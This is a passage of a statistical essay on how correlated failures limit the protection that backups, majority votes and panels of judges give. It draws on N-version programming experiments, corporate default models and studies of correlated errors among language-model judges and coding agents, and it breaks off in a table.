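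*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates the design effect directly from the variance of the votes. Five language models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. If their answers had been independent, the number of positive votes per package would have had a variance of 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. This ratio implies a correlation of about 0.52 and makes the five models worth 1.6 independent evaluations.

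However, the correlation of 0.52 is between the models' answers, not their errors. Models that are both right will agree, so this method would count five perfect models as one evaluation. Measuring how much the models protect against one another's errors would require the correlation between those errors, which could be lower or higher than 0.52.

Kish's number also describes only the spread of an average, so it misses any bias that the systems share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, asked language models for rough estimates of physical and demographic quantities, and averaged the answers of up to 30 agents running the same model. They measured errors in orders of magnitude. If the agents have a constant bias b, an error variance σ² and an error correlation ρ, the mean squared error of the average is

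b² + σ²/m,

where m is Kish's number. More agents never reduce b². One of the models overestimated by a factor of about five on average, and since ρ measures only deviations from the average error, a constant bias like this leaves no trace in it.

Most of the error in the experiment was bias specific to each question. An agent that overestimated a quantity once tended to overestimate it every time. This bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging any number of agents running the same model could have removed only the other 13%. Averaging five of them reduced the typical error by about 6%. A team of five models from different developers had an error 26% below that of its average member, because the models' biases partly cancelled.

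### When some pairs are more correlated than others

Kish's formula uses a single average correlation, which can hide a cluster of near-identical systems. One alternative uses the correlation matrix, a table of the failure correlations between every pair of systems, with 1s on the diagonal. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λmax, measures the strongest pattern of variation that the systems share, and the effective number of systems is n/λmax. This equals n when the systems are uncorrelated, because λmax is then 1, and falls to 1 when they always fail together.

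If every pair has correlation ρ, λmax is 1 + (n − 1)ρ and n/λmax equals Kish's number. Otherwise, n/λmax is never larger than Kish's number calculated from the average correlation. With positive correlations, the two are equal whenever each system has the same total correlation with the others. They differ when some systems belong to a tight cluster and others do not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained 2.18 from Kish's formula and 2.16 from the eigenvalue for a panel of nine language models, so that panel had little such imbalance.

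These measures can disagree. Suppose five of ten systems are copies of one model and always fail together, while the other five fail independently of everything else. The average pairwise correlation is 10/45, or 0.22, so Kish's number is 3.3. The largest eigenvalue is 5, which gives an effective number of 2. But for joint failure the set is worth six systems, because all ten fail only if the copied model and each of the other five systems fail independently.

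Kish's number is low here because the copies make up half of any average. The eigenvalue version is lower still because it is based on the weighted combination of systems with the most shared variation, which is the average of the five copies, and the other systems have little effect on it. It would suit someone worried about a single dominant cluster, but would badly undervalue this set as a chain of backups.

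The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues instead of only the largest, dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. For equal correlations it is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²), or 5.5 for the ten systems with ρ = 0.3, about twice Kish's number, because squaring makes weak correlations count for little. The ratio reasonably describes how many separate patterns the failures follow, but it does not give the variance of the share of systems that fail, let alone the chance that they all fail.

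Other measures can differ from Kish's by more than this. In Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining expert judgements, analysts test each expert on seed questions with known answers and check how often the truth falls in each of the expert's stated probability ranges. Answers to related seed questions are correlated, so a long list tests an expert less thoroughly than it appears to. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) derives an effective number of questions for this test. If the correlation between the underlying normal variables is at least 0.25, no list is worth more than about 15 independent questions. Kish's formula, applied to the average of the same variables, gives a limit of 4.

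### The chance that all systems fail

For a set of backups, the natural effective number is the m for which m independent systems would all fail equally often. This means solving pᵐ = P(all fail), so

m = ln P(all fail) / ln p.

With p = 0.1, each additional unit of m divides the chance of joint failure by ten. The table applies this to the models compared earlier, all with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3. The last column uses the lowest chance of joint failure that shared conditions allow.

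| Number of systems (n) | Kish | Common shock | One-factor Gaussian | Beta-binomial | Lowest joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 43.7 |

The Kish number has the same ceiling of 3.3 for every column after Kish's, but most of those columns do not level off at 3.3. In the common-shock model, the joint-failure number stops rising at 1.5, less than half the ceiling. In the beta-binomial model, it passes 3.3 soon after twenty systems and keeps rising by about 0.6 each time the number of systems doubles. The limit on how far averaging can steady the share of failures therefore does not limit how much protection backups can give, and a high Kish number does not guarantee that protection.

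Unlike Kish's number, the joint-failure number also depends on p. It falls as p falls, because a given ρ raises the probability of joint failure by a larger factor when failures are rare. If ρ = 0.1 and each of two systems fails one time in ten, the pair counts as 1.7 independent systems. If each fails one time in a thousand, the pair counts as 1.3, and the number approaches 1 as p approaches 0.

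### Majority votes

The classical argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose independently between two options, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority in a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and the chance that it is wrong falls exponentially to zero as the group grows. If each of n voters is wrong with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²), so the majority of a hundred independent voters with p = 0.1 would be wrong less than once in ten trillion votes.

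When systems share conditions, Condorcet's theorem applies separately under each set of conditions, with Q in place of p. The majority of a large group is almost always right when Q is below one half and almost always wrong when Q is above it. As the group grows, the chance of majority failure therefore approaches the probability that Q exceeds one half. This limit is above zero if some conditions make each system more likely to be wrong than right.

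Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate this limit for the one-factor Gaussian model. There Q depends on a shared normal variable Z, and Q equals one half when Z equals Φ⁻¹(p)/√r, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the failure threshold. Q is higher for any lower Z. The error of an unlimited pool therefore tends to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r).

Suppose each system fails with probability p = 0.1 and the latent correlation is r = 0.57, which matches ρ = 0.3. The failure threshold is then −1.28 and √r is 0.755, so the majority of an unlimited pool is wrong when the shared variable falls below −1.70, which happens about 4.5% of the time. The majority of three independent systems with the same p would be wrong 2.8% of the time. The unlimited pool is therefore worth more than one independent system but less than three, although Kish's ceiling for the same pool is 3.3.

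The correlation in the formula is the latent correlation, r. Putting ρ = 0.3 under the square root instead would give a floor of about 1%, less than a quarter of the correct figure. The floor falls to zero as r does, which is Condorcet's result, and rises to p, the error of a single system, as r approaches 1. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average r of 0.55 between 12 language models on yes-or-no medical questions and 0.90 on the sentiment of film reviews. At r = 0.90 and p = 0.1, the floor would be 8.8%, so voting would reduce the error very little.

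The result assumes that all the models are equally accurate, that every pair has the same latent correlation and that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Under those assumptions, no way of combining the votes beats a simple majority. Real models differ in accuracy, so a rule that learns from past answers which patterns of votes to trust can do somewhat better. But it needs far more data as models are added, because k models can produce 2ᵏ patterns of votes. When Turkmen and colleagues used such a rule on MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, a well-chosen group of six models had an error rate of 14.1%. With all 13 models, the error rate rose to about 17%, higher than the best single model's rate of roughly 15%. They attribute most of this rise to patterns too rare to learn from.

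The choice of model affects votes differently from backups. In the beta-binomial model with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, Q exceeds one half on about 4.5% of occasions, the same as in the Gaussian model. The two models differ mainly in much rarer conditions, which affect joint failure but not the limit for votes. The common-shock model is the worst of the three for backups, but its limit for votes is lower, at 3.2%.

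The arithmetic for three voters explains the reversal. A majority of three fails when at least two systems fail, so its probability is

3 × P(two given systems both fail) − 2 × P(all three fail).

p and ρ fix the first term, so a higher chance that all three systems fail together means a lower chance of majority failure, because failures of different pairs then fall on the same votes instead of separate ones. In the example, majority failure occurs 4.6% of the time under the common-shock model and 7.1% under the Gaussian. If the three systems never all fail together, which is possible with the same p and ρ, it occurs 11.1% of the time, making the vote less reliable than any single system.

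Voting can also add errors in large groups. If Q is just above one half on 14.4% of occasions and about 0.03 on the rest, p is still 0.1 and ρ is still 0.3, but an unlimited pool of voters is wrong 14.4% of the time. If Q is instead 0 or 0.37, the pool is almost never wrong. Pairwise correlation therefore does not determine whether voting removes nearly all errors or adds to them.

Statisticians and political scientists studied correlated juries long before language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič credit Philip Boland (1989) and Krishna Ladha (1992) with the result that positive correlation multiplies the variance of the vote count by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is Kish's design effect. This is why the vote count of a large correlated jury remains unpredictable. Calculating the chance of a wrong majority requires the whole distribution of Q, as the examples above show.

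Fortuna and Bertalanič do prove a limit on how much voting can change accuracy that needs only p and ρ. For a choice between two answers, the accuracy of a very large team differs from that of its average member by at most

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

If each system errs with probability Q under given conditions, replacing one system with a majority vote of unlimited size changes the error rate by Q or 1 − Q, whichever is smaller, which is never more than 2Q(1 − Q). Averaging over conditions gives the formula. If each system is wrong half the time and ρ is 0.8, voting can change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

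They tested the limit on 13 open-weight models and five sets of questions, using teams of up to 30 agents that ran the same model. Gains stayed within the limit for all 65 combinations of model and question set, and averaged about a tenth to a fifth of what it allows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and going from two agents to thirty raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.3 percentage points. But at least one of the thirty agents was right on 54.4% of problems, so the team is worth about 1.9 independent agents to anyone who can recognise a correct answer.

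Most of these models had to give an answer before explaining it, which lowered their accuracy and made repeated answers more alike. The two models that reasoned first had a lower average correlation, 0.66 against 0.81, and their voting accuracy rose by 2.8 and 7.2 points as the number of agents went from one to thirty.

A higher effective number does not guarantee a better vote if the members differ in skill. Fortuna and Bertalanič also searched for the best team of five different models. The team chosen most often had a correlation of 0.37 and a Kish number of 2.0, well above the values for copies of one model. Its vote was right 83.2% of the time, 22 percentage points more than its average member but 3.6 points less than its strongest, so someone who already knew which model was strongest would have done better using it alone.

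### Capital for a fleet of agents

A company that runs hundreds of AI agents needs to know how large its total loss might be in a bad period and how much money to set aside. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated this for a fleet of customer-service agents. The two work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, and they describe the paper as preliminary and the views as their own.

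Covering losses at the 99% level required $2,245 of capital for a single agent. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, it required only $153 per agent, because a bad session for one agent usually coincides with ordinary sessions for the others. When the 256 agents shared one base model, the figure was $782 per agent, about five times as much. The expected loss was $59 per agent in every case, so sharing a model raised the capital requirement by making bad sessions coincide, without making the average session costlier.

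The simulation covers 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do harm. An attack occurs in 3% of sessions, and a one-factor Gaussian model with r = 0.55 determines which agents it hits together. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, the share of the damage that the company can recover falls from 85% to 25%, and each harmful action reaches 2.5 times as far. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real agents. The capital figures leave out irreversible transfers, which have a median size of $80,000 in the simulation. Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital is no substitute for preventing such transfers.

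Agents in the shared fleet each need 65% less capital than the $2,245 they would need if they always failed together. The fleet therefore earns some credit for diversification, although Nagaraj and Lee describe its agents as failing almost in unison and earning none. The usual rule is that capital above the expected loss falls with the square root of the number of independent agents. By that rule, nine independent agents would need about $790 each, which is about what each agent in the shared fleet needs, so the fleet's 256 agents are worth roughly nine independent ones. The rule is only approximate here, since it gives $196 each for 256 independent agents, compared with $153 in the simulation.

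Raising r from 0.55 to 0.80 changed none of the results for a single agent. A company that tests its agents one at a time, against limits written for one agent, would therefore not see that a more closely correlated fleet requires more capital.

### Which number for which decision

Kish's number suits decisions that depend on an average and its spread. An analyst who averages the scores of ten AI judges can use it to widen a confidence interval, and an insurer can use it to estimate roughly how much the share of clients with a claim will vary from year to year. To set capital, the insurer needs the upper tail of the total loss, which a variance does not determine, so it has to simulate the losses or fit a full distribution. If only some of the systems are closely related, the eigenvalue version is a useful check, because a large gap between the two numbers indicates a dominant cluster.

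An operator with backups should use the joint-failure number, and an operator that uses majority voting should compare its majority failure rate with that of three, five or seven independent voters. Both methods require data on how often many systems fail at once. With that data, the failure rate is more useful than any effective number, which only helps to explain the rate.

The most dangerous mistake is to take Kish's number from a report on correlation and use it as the exponent in pⁿ. The mistake can go unnoticed when p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3. Ten systems then have a Kish number of 2.7, and 0.1²·⁷ is 0.2%, which happens to be almost exactly the beta-binomial probability of joint failure. Under a common shock, the true probability would be 16 times higher.

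Using Kish's number as an exponent underestimates the chance of joint failure much more when failures are rare. Suppose two systems each fail once in a thousand occasions, and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.1. Kish's number is 1.8, and raising the failure rate to that power gives a 3.5 in a million chance that both fail. The exact formula for two systems, which needs no model of shared conditions, gives 101 in a million, or 29 times as much.

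For ten such systems Kish's number is 5.3, and the same step gives a chance of joint failure of about 10⁻¹⁶. If the correlation comes from shared conditions, the chance at this p and ρ must be at least about 10⁻¹², more than 6,000 times that figure. The beta-binomial model gives 2 × 10⁻⁸. If a single shared fault causes the correlation, all ten fail together about once in 10,000 occasions.

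## If systems fail together because some cases are hard, are they still independent?

Systems that fail together only because some cases are hard are independent among cases of equal difficulty, but not over the whole population of cases, which determines how often they all fail. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard, and each system fails on half of the hard cases and none of the others. Suppose also that on a hard case, one system's failure does not change the chance that another fails. Each system's overall failure probability p is then 0.1. If ten such systems were independent over the whole population, they would all fail together on 10⁻⁸% of cases. Instead, they all fail together on 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.02%, of cases, which is about two million times as often.

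### What partial correlation removes

Partial correlation is the correlation left between two systems' failures after an analyst holds a third variable, such as difficulty, fixed. If ρ is the failure correlation, and d₁ and d₂ are the correlations of each system's failures with difficulty, the partial correlation is

(ρ − d₁d₂) / √((1 − d₁²)(1 − d₂²)).

The product d₁d₂ is the part of ρ that difficulty accounts for, and the denominator rescales the rest. If ρ is 0.4 and each system's correlation with difficulty is 0.5, the result is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2. Difficulty then explains some of the correlation, and something else, such as shared training data, must explain the remainder.

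In the example with hard cases, ρ is 0.44 and each system's correlation with difficulty is 0.67. The square of 0.67 is also 0.44, so the partial correlation is zero. But we need to use ρ = 0.44 for the two-system formula to give the correct 5% chance that both fail. Using the partial correlation instead would give 1%.

A partial correlation of zero still helps to find causes. It suggests that developers should improve the systems on hard cases, or send those cases to a person, and that stopping the systems from communicating would achieve little. It also helps to predict what happens when the mix of cases changes. If hard cases rise from a fifth of the total to half, ten of these systems all fail on about 0.05% of cases instead of 0.02%.

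The formula works properly only if the chance of failure rises in a straight line with the difficulty score. Suppose equal numbers of cases have difficulty scores of 0, 1 and 2, and each system fails on 30% of the cases with a score of 2 and on no others. Even if the systems fail independently at every score, the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.07 rather than 0.

Measuring a case's difficulty by the share of the same systems that fail on it causes a worse problem, which studies of language models have to avoid. With n similar systems, holding that share fixed always produces a partial correlation of −1/(n − 1) between any two systems' failures, whatever caused them.

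### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and the programs vote on each output. In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why the programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) sets out and extends Eckhardt and Lee's argument.

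A finished program either fails on a given input or works, so the chance element lies in which program a team happens to write. Eckhardt and Lee treat development as a random draw from all the programs that the team might have produced. The difficulty θ of an input is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on it. Two isolated teams that use the same methods make independent draws, so their programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

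P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Here θ has the same role as the shifting failure probability Q in the earlier models. The probability that the programs fail together is greater than p² unless every input is equally difficult, which is implausible for any real task.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that the teams might have written. Salako and Strigini point out that the programs in one pair may never fail together, while those in another may fail only together.

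An analyst cannot test whether two finished programs are independent by holding the exact input fixed, because each program then gives the same outcome every time, leaving no variation to correlate. As the analyst divides the cases more finely, less correlation remains within each division, but the programs still fail together just as often overall.

### Different methods find different inputs hard

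In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or algorithms. Each method then has its own difficulty for every input, θ_A or θ_B, and

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can be zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

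Suppose half of a program's inputs involve dates and half involve currencies. Programs written by method A fail on a date with probability 0.18 and on a currency with probability 0.02, and for method B these probabilities are swapped. Every program then has an overall failure probability of p = 0.1. Two programs written by the same method both fail on 1.64% of inputs, but two written by different methods both fail on only 0.36%, well below the 1% expected under independence.

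This is the theoretical case for deliberate diversity, which Littlewood and Miller supported with a theorem. If a pair of programs written by method A fails together as often, on average, as a pair written by method B, then a mixed pair fails together no more often than either. The proof is that (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_Aθ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B², and the same holds after averaging over inputs.

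Under the theorem, a mixed pair can still do worse than two programs written by the better method. If every input is half as difficult for method B as for method A, a mixed pair fails together twice as often as two programs written by method B. The theorem also does not give the size of any gain from mixing, which may be small if, for example, an ambiguous specification misleads teams whatever language they use.

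### Teams that influence one another

Both models assume that the teams work in complete isolation, but in practice they may share a manager, a deadline or a set of tests. Salako and Strigini treat any such factor that varies unpredictably as a common influence. This influence adds a third term to Littlewood and Miller's formula, the average covariance that it creates between the two difficulties on a single input. The programs are then no longer independent, even given the input.

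Suppose two teams make the same mistake in their programs, and a random set of tests would expose it half the time. If both programs go through the same set, the mistake survives in both half the time. If each goes through its own random set, the mistake survives in both only a quarter of the time, although each program is just as reliable as before. More generally, Salako and Strigini prove that for teams with identical methods, replacing a common influence with two separate ones, drawn independently from the same distribution, never makes joint failure more likely on average.

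Cancelling the tests would make each program worse, so the result does not justify it. Communication between teams can also reduce joint failure, even when it raises the conditional failure probability c. For example, sending the answer to one team's question to both teams might reduce p from 0.1 to 0.05 but raise c from 0.3 to 0.5. Joint failure, pc, would then fall from 3% to 2.5%. Salako and Strigini report that Boeing decided against diverse application software for its 777 airliner on the grounds that isolating the teams would impede communication. They object that this treats isolation as all or nothing, when some communication might be better than either extreme.

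A manager can also use a common influence to make the teams' choices differ. If the manager lets each team choose its own algorithm but forbids them to choose the same one, the teams' mistakes on a given input may become negatively correlated.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, using 15 conditions such as whether the echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius.

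The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected under independence at 127. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

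The published counts also show that the chance of failure rises with each earlier failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.07% of inputs. When it fails, a second randomly chosen program fails 1.8% of the time, and when both fail, a third fails 8.5% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this rise. The average failure correlation is only about 0.018, but because failures are so rare, two programs fail together 26 times as often as p², where p is the 0.07% average failure rate.

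Redundancy still helped a great deal. By the same counts, a majority vote of three programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so the Irvine program would have been useless as its backup.

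About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases when a computer's precision is limited. More than one student forgot that the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the order of the points. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification.

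The statistical test alone could not show that hard inputs caused the excess joint failures, because copying between students could also have caused them. However, shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and people could easily have made the same mistakes separately, so difficulty is the more likely explanation.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a task with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In the UCLA group's own study, teams wrote six programs in six languages, and the 82 faults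 removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults. Some of their own programs had done so because of mistakes in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA study reported no failure rates, so it could not show that failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also argued that the study's 64-page specification reduced diversity by prescribing the algorithms.

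Their strongest evidence was another experiment, led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the experiment, and its co-authors include both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

The critics may have been right that a stricter process would have removed many of the faults. Removing them would reduce p, but it would not show that the remaining faults cause failures independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence for only one application and did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming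 independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

### Programs written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce separately written programs, and researchers have begun using them to repeat these experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents, tools that use a language model to write software. With 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 69 attempts, of which 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

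That excess looks milder than the one in 1986, but the count is the same whether two programs fail on an input or many do. Ron and colleagues' voting results imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. So when one randomly picked program fails, a second also fails about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the students' programs.

Most of the faulty programs got the same two conditions wrong, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification,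 but this one looks more like a mistake in geometry, as in 1986.

Majority votes of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the averages would be about 123 for votes and 173 for single programs. A vote cannot correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs make it. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so a developer who knew this would have done better with any one of them than with an average vote.

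In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a wider set of tasks, consisting of 224 programming-contest problems. They analysed ordinary tests separately from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which roughly holds difficulty fixed. Failures were still correlated within each group. Voting among five solutions raised the chance of passing every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. That share was 24% when all five solutions came from one model.

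Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures align more closely on edge cases than on ordinary tests, but their scores give little evidence of a stronger correlation. The average score for shared failures was 3.39 on edge cases and 2.04 on ordinary tests. The score is the number of standard deviations from independence, so it rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and that difference alone would raise the score from 2.04 to about 3.0.

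The results give some support to Littlewood and Miller's case for diversity. On ordinary tests, the least correlated pair of models scored 0.80 and the most correlated pair of weak models scored 2.40, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied both classical models to programs from 14 language models and to older programs written by people. They found that pairing AI-written programs can improve reliability, especially when the programs come from different sources, but the gain depends on the task, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

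### Hidden factors in corporate defaults

Credit researchers have asked a similar question about companies, which tend to default in clusters. Some causes are easy to observe, such as a fall in the stock market that weakens many firms at once. In *Common Failings* (2007), Sanjiv Das, Darrell Duffie, Nikunj Kapadia and Leandro Saita tested whether observed factors explain all the clustering among US firms. They used a model in which each firm's default rate changes with its own financial condition and with the wider market.

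If firms default independently once these rates are known, the number of defaults should vary only as much as a count of unrelated rare events. Over periods in which the model predicts ten defaults, for instance, the variance should also be ten. The researchers found more clustering than this and rejected the hypothesis that the observed factors were enough to explain it.

Duffie, Andreas Eckner, Guillaume Horel and Saita then added a hidden factor in *Frailty Correlated Default* (2009). Frailty, a term from medical statistics, here means an unobserved condition that raises or lowers every firm's default rate together. The model infers its level partly from the defaults themselves, because a run of unexpected defaults suggests that frailty is high. Estimates that left it out understated the chance of very large losses on a portfolio of loans. Unexplained clustering of defaults could also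 come from contagion.

Even a lender that has identified the hidden factor cannot know its future level, so it must average over the possible levels. Suppose the factor makes every firm's default probability either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal chance, and firms default independently once its level is fixed. Two given firms then default together only 25% more often than they would if each defaulted independently with a constant probability of 1%, but ten given firms all default together about 29 times as often as they would in that case.

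## How correlated are the failures of today's AI systems?

Language models fail together far more often than independent systems would, even when they come from different developers. In a study of nine models from seven developers, the failure correlation ρ averaged 0.39, so by Kish's number the nine are equivalent to about two independent models. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than if they were guessing at random. Using models from different developers usually lowers the correlation, but sometimes only slightly. All of these results come from tests with known answers or human ratings, and many of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

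### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Some studies report ρ, and others report how often two models' wrong answers match when both fail. Neither number determines the other. Suppose two models fail on the same four-option questions but pick their wrong answers at random. Then ρ is 1, but their wrong answers match only a third of the time. If the models instead fail independently, but each question has one wrong option that both models choose whenever they fail, ρ is 0 and their wrong answers always match.

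A second model will seldom have the right answer when the first is wrong if ρ is high. If wrong answers usually match, people cannot detect errors by comparing the models.

### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards that use versions of the MMLU exam questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

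Wrong answers can match more often than random choice would predict even when models choose independently, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 70% of the models that fail a question choose one wrong option and 15% choose each of the other two, two of them choosing independently will match 53.5% of the time. Much of the 60% agreement on Helm could therefore come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Matching wrong answers mislead someone who uses two models to check each other, whatever the cause, but a researcher who wants to know whether the models share a flaw has to separate the two explanations.

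In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. Models have habits, such as avoiding option D, that can make their wrong answers match. Ding therefore calculated how often wrong answers would match if each model kept its habits but was otherwise unrelated to the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as gpt-4.1 on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong (67%, against 31% expected). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14 (71%, against 38% expected), and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%, against 27% expected). The Opus result was not statistically significant, and Ding describes the whole comparison as exploratory.

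Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also corrected for tempting wrong options. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match. They then scored the pair on its number of identical wrong answers, where 0 means no more than chance predicts and 1 is the maximum. Average scores for groups of pairs ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17, so some shared failure remained after the correction. The score still includes the effect of hard questions, because the chance prediction uses each model's error rate over the whole benchmark.

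*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and co-authors, 2025) introduces another measure. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for accuracy, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. It can therefore detect that two models both gave an option substantial probability, even if only one of them chose it. It also counts agreement on correct answers, so it measures general similarity, not only joint failure.

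Matching errors distort the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each developer grade the other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

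### A panel of nine judges

Kohli measured ρ directly for nine models acting as judges, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common one.

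A typical judge was wrong on about 32% of the sentence pairs. Across the 36 pairs of judges, ρ ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about four items in 100,000. If at least one of the nine needs to be right, the panel does as well as about 2.6 independent judges, slightly more than its Kish number of 2.18.

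With p = 0.325 and ρ = 0.39, the beta-binomial model described earlier predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 4.7% of items and all right on 28.8%, close to the observed 5.1% and 29.0%. The common-shock model predicts that all nine will be wrong on 15.8%, about three times the observed rate. The panel's failures therefore fit a gradual range of item difficulty better than a distinct block of items that every judge gets wrong. We cannot tell from a thousand items and nine judges whether this would still be true of a much larger panel.

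All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. A unanimous verdict was much more reliable than a single judge's, but Kohli estimates that only 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong if the judges were independent. All nine judges were also wrong on 22 other items, but they split between the two wrong labels, so a reader would at least have had their disagreement as a warning.

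Kohli repeated the measurement on three other tests. SNLI has the same task as the main test, MNLI, but different sentences. In AlphaNLI, a model chooses which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench, it chooses the better of two chatbot replies.

| Test | Average ρ | Kish's number | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
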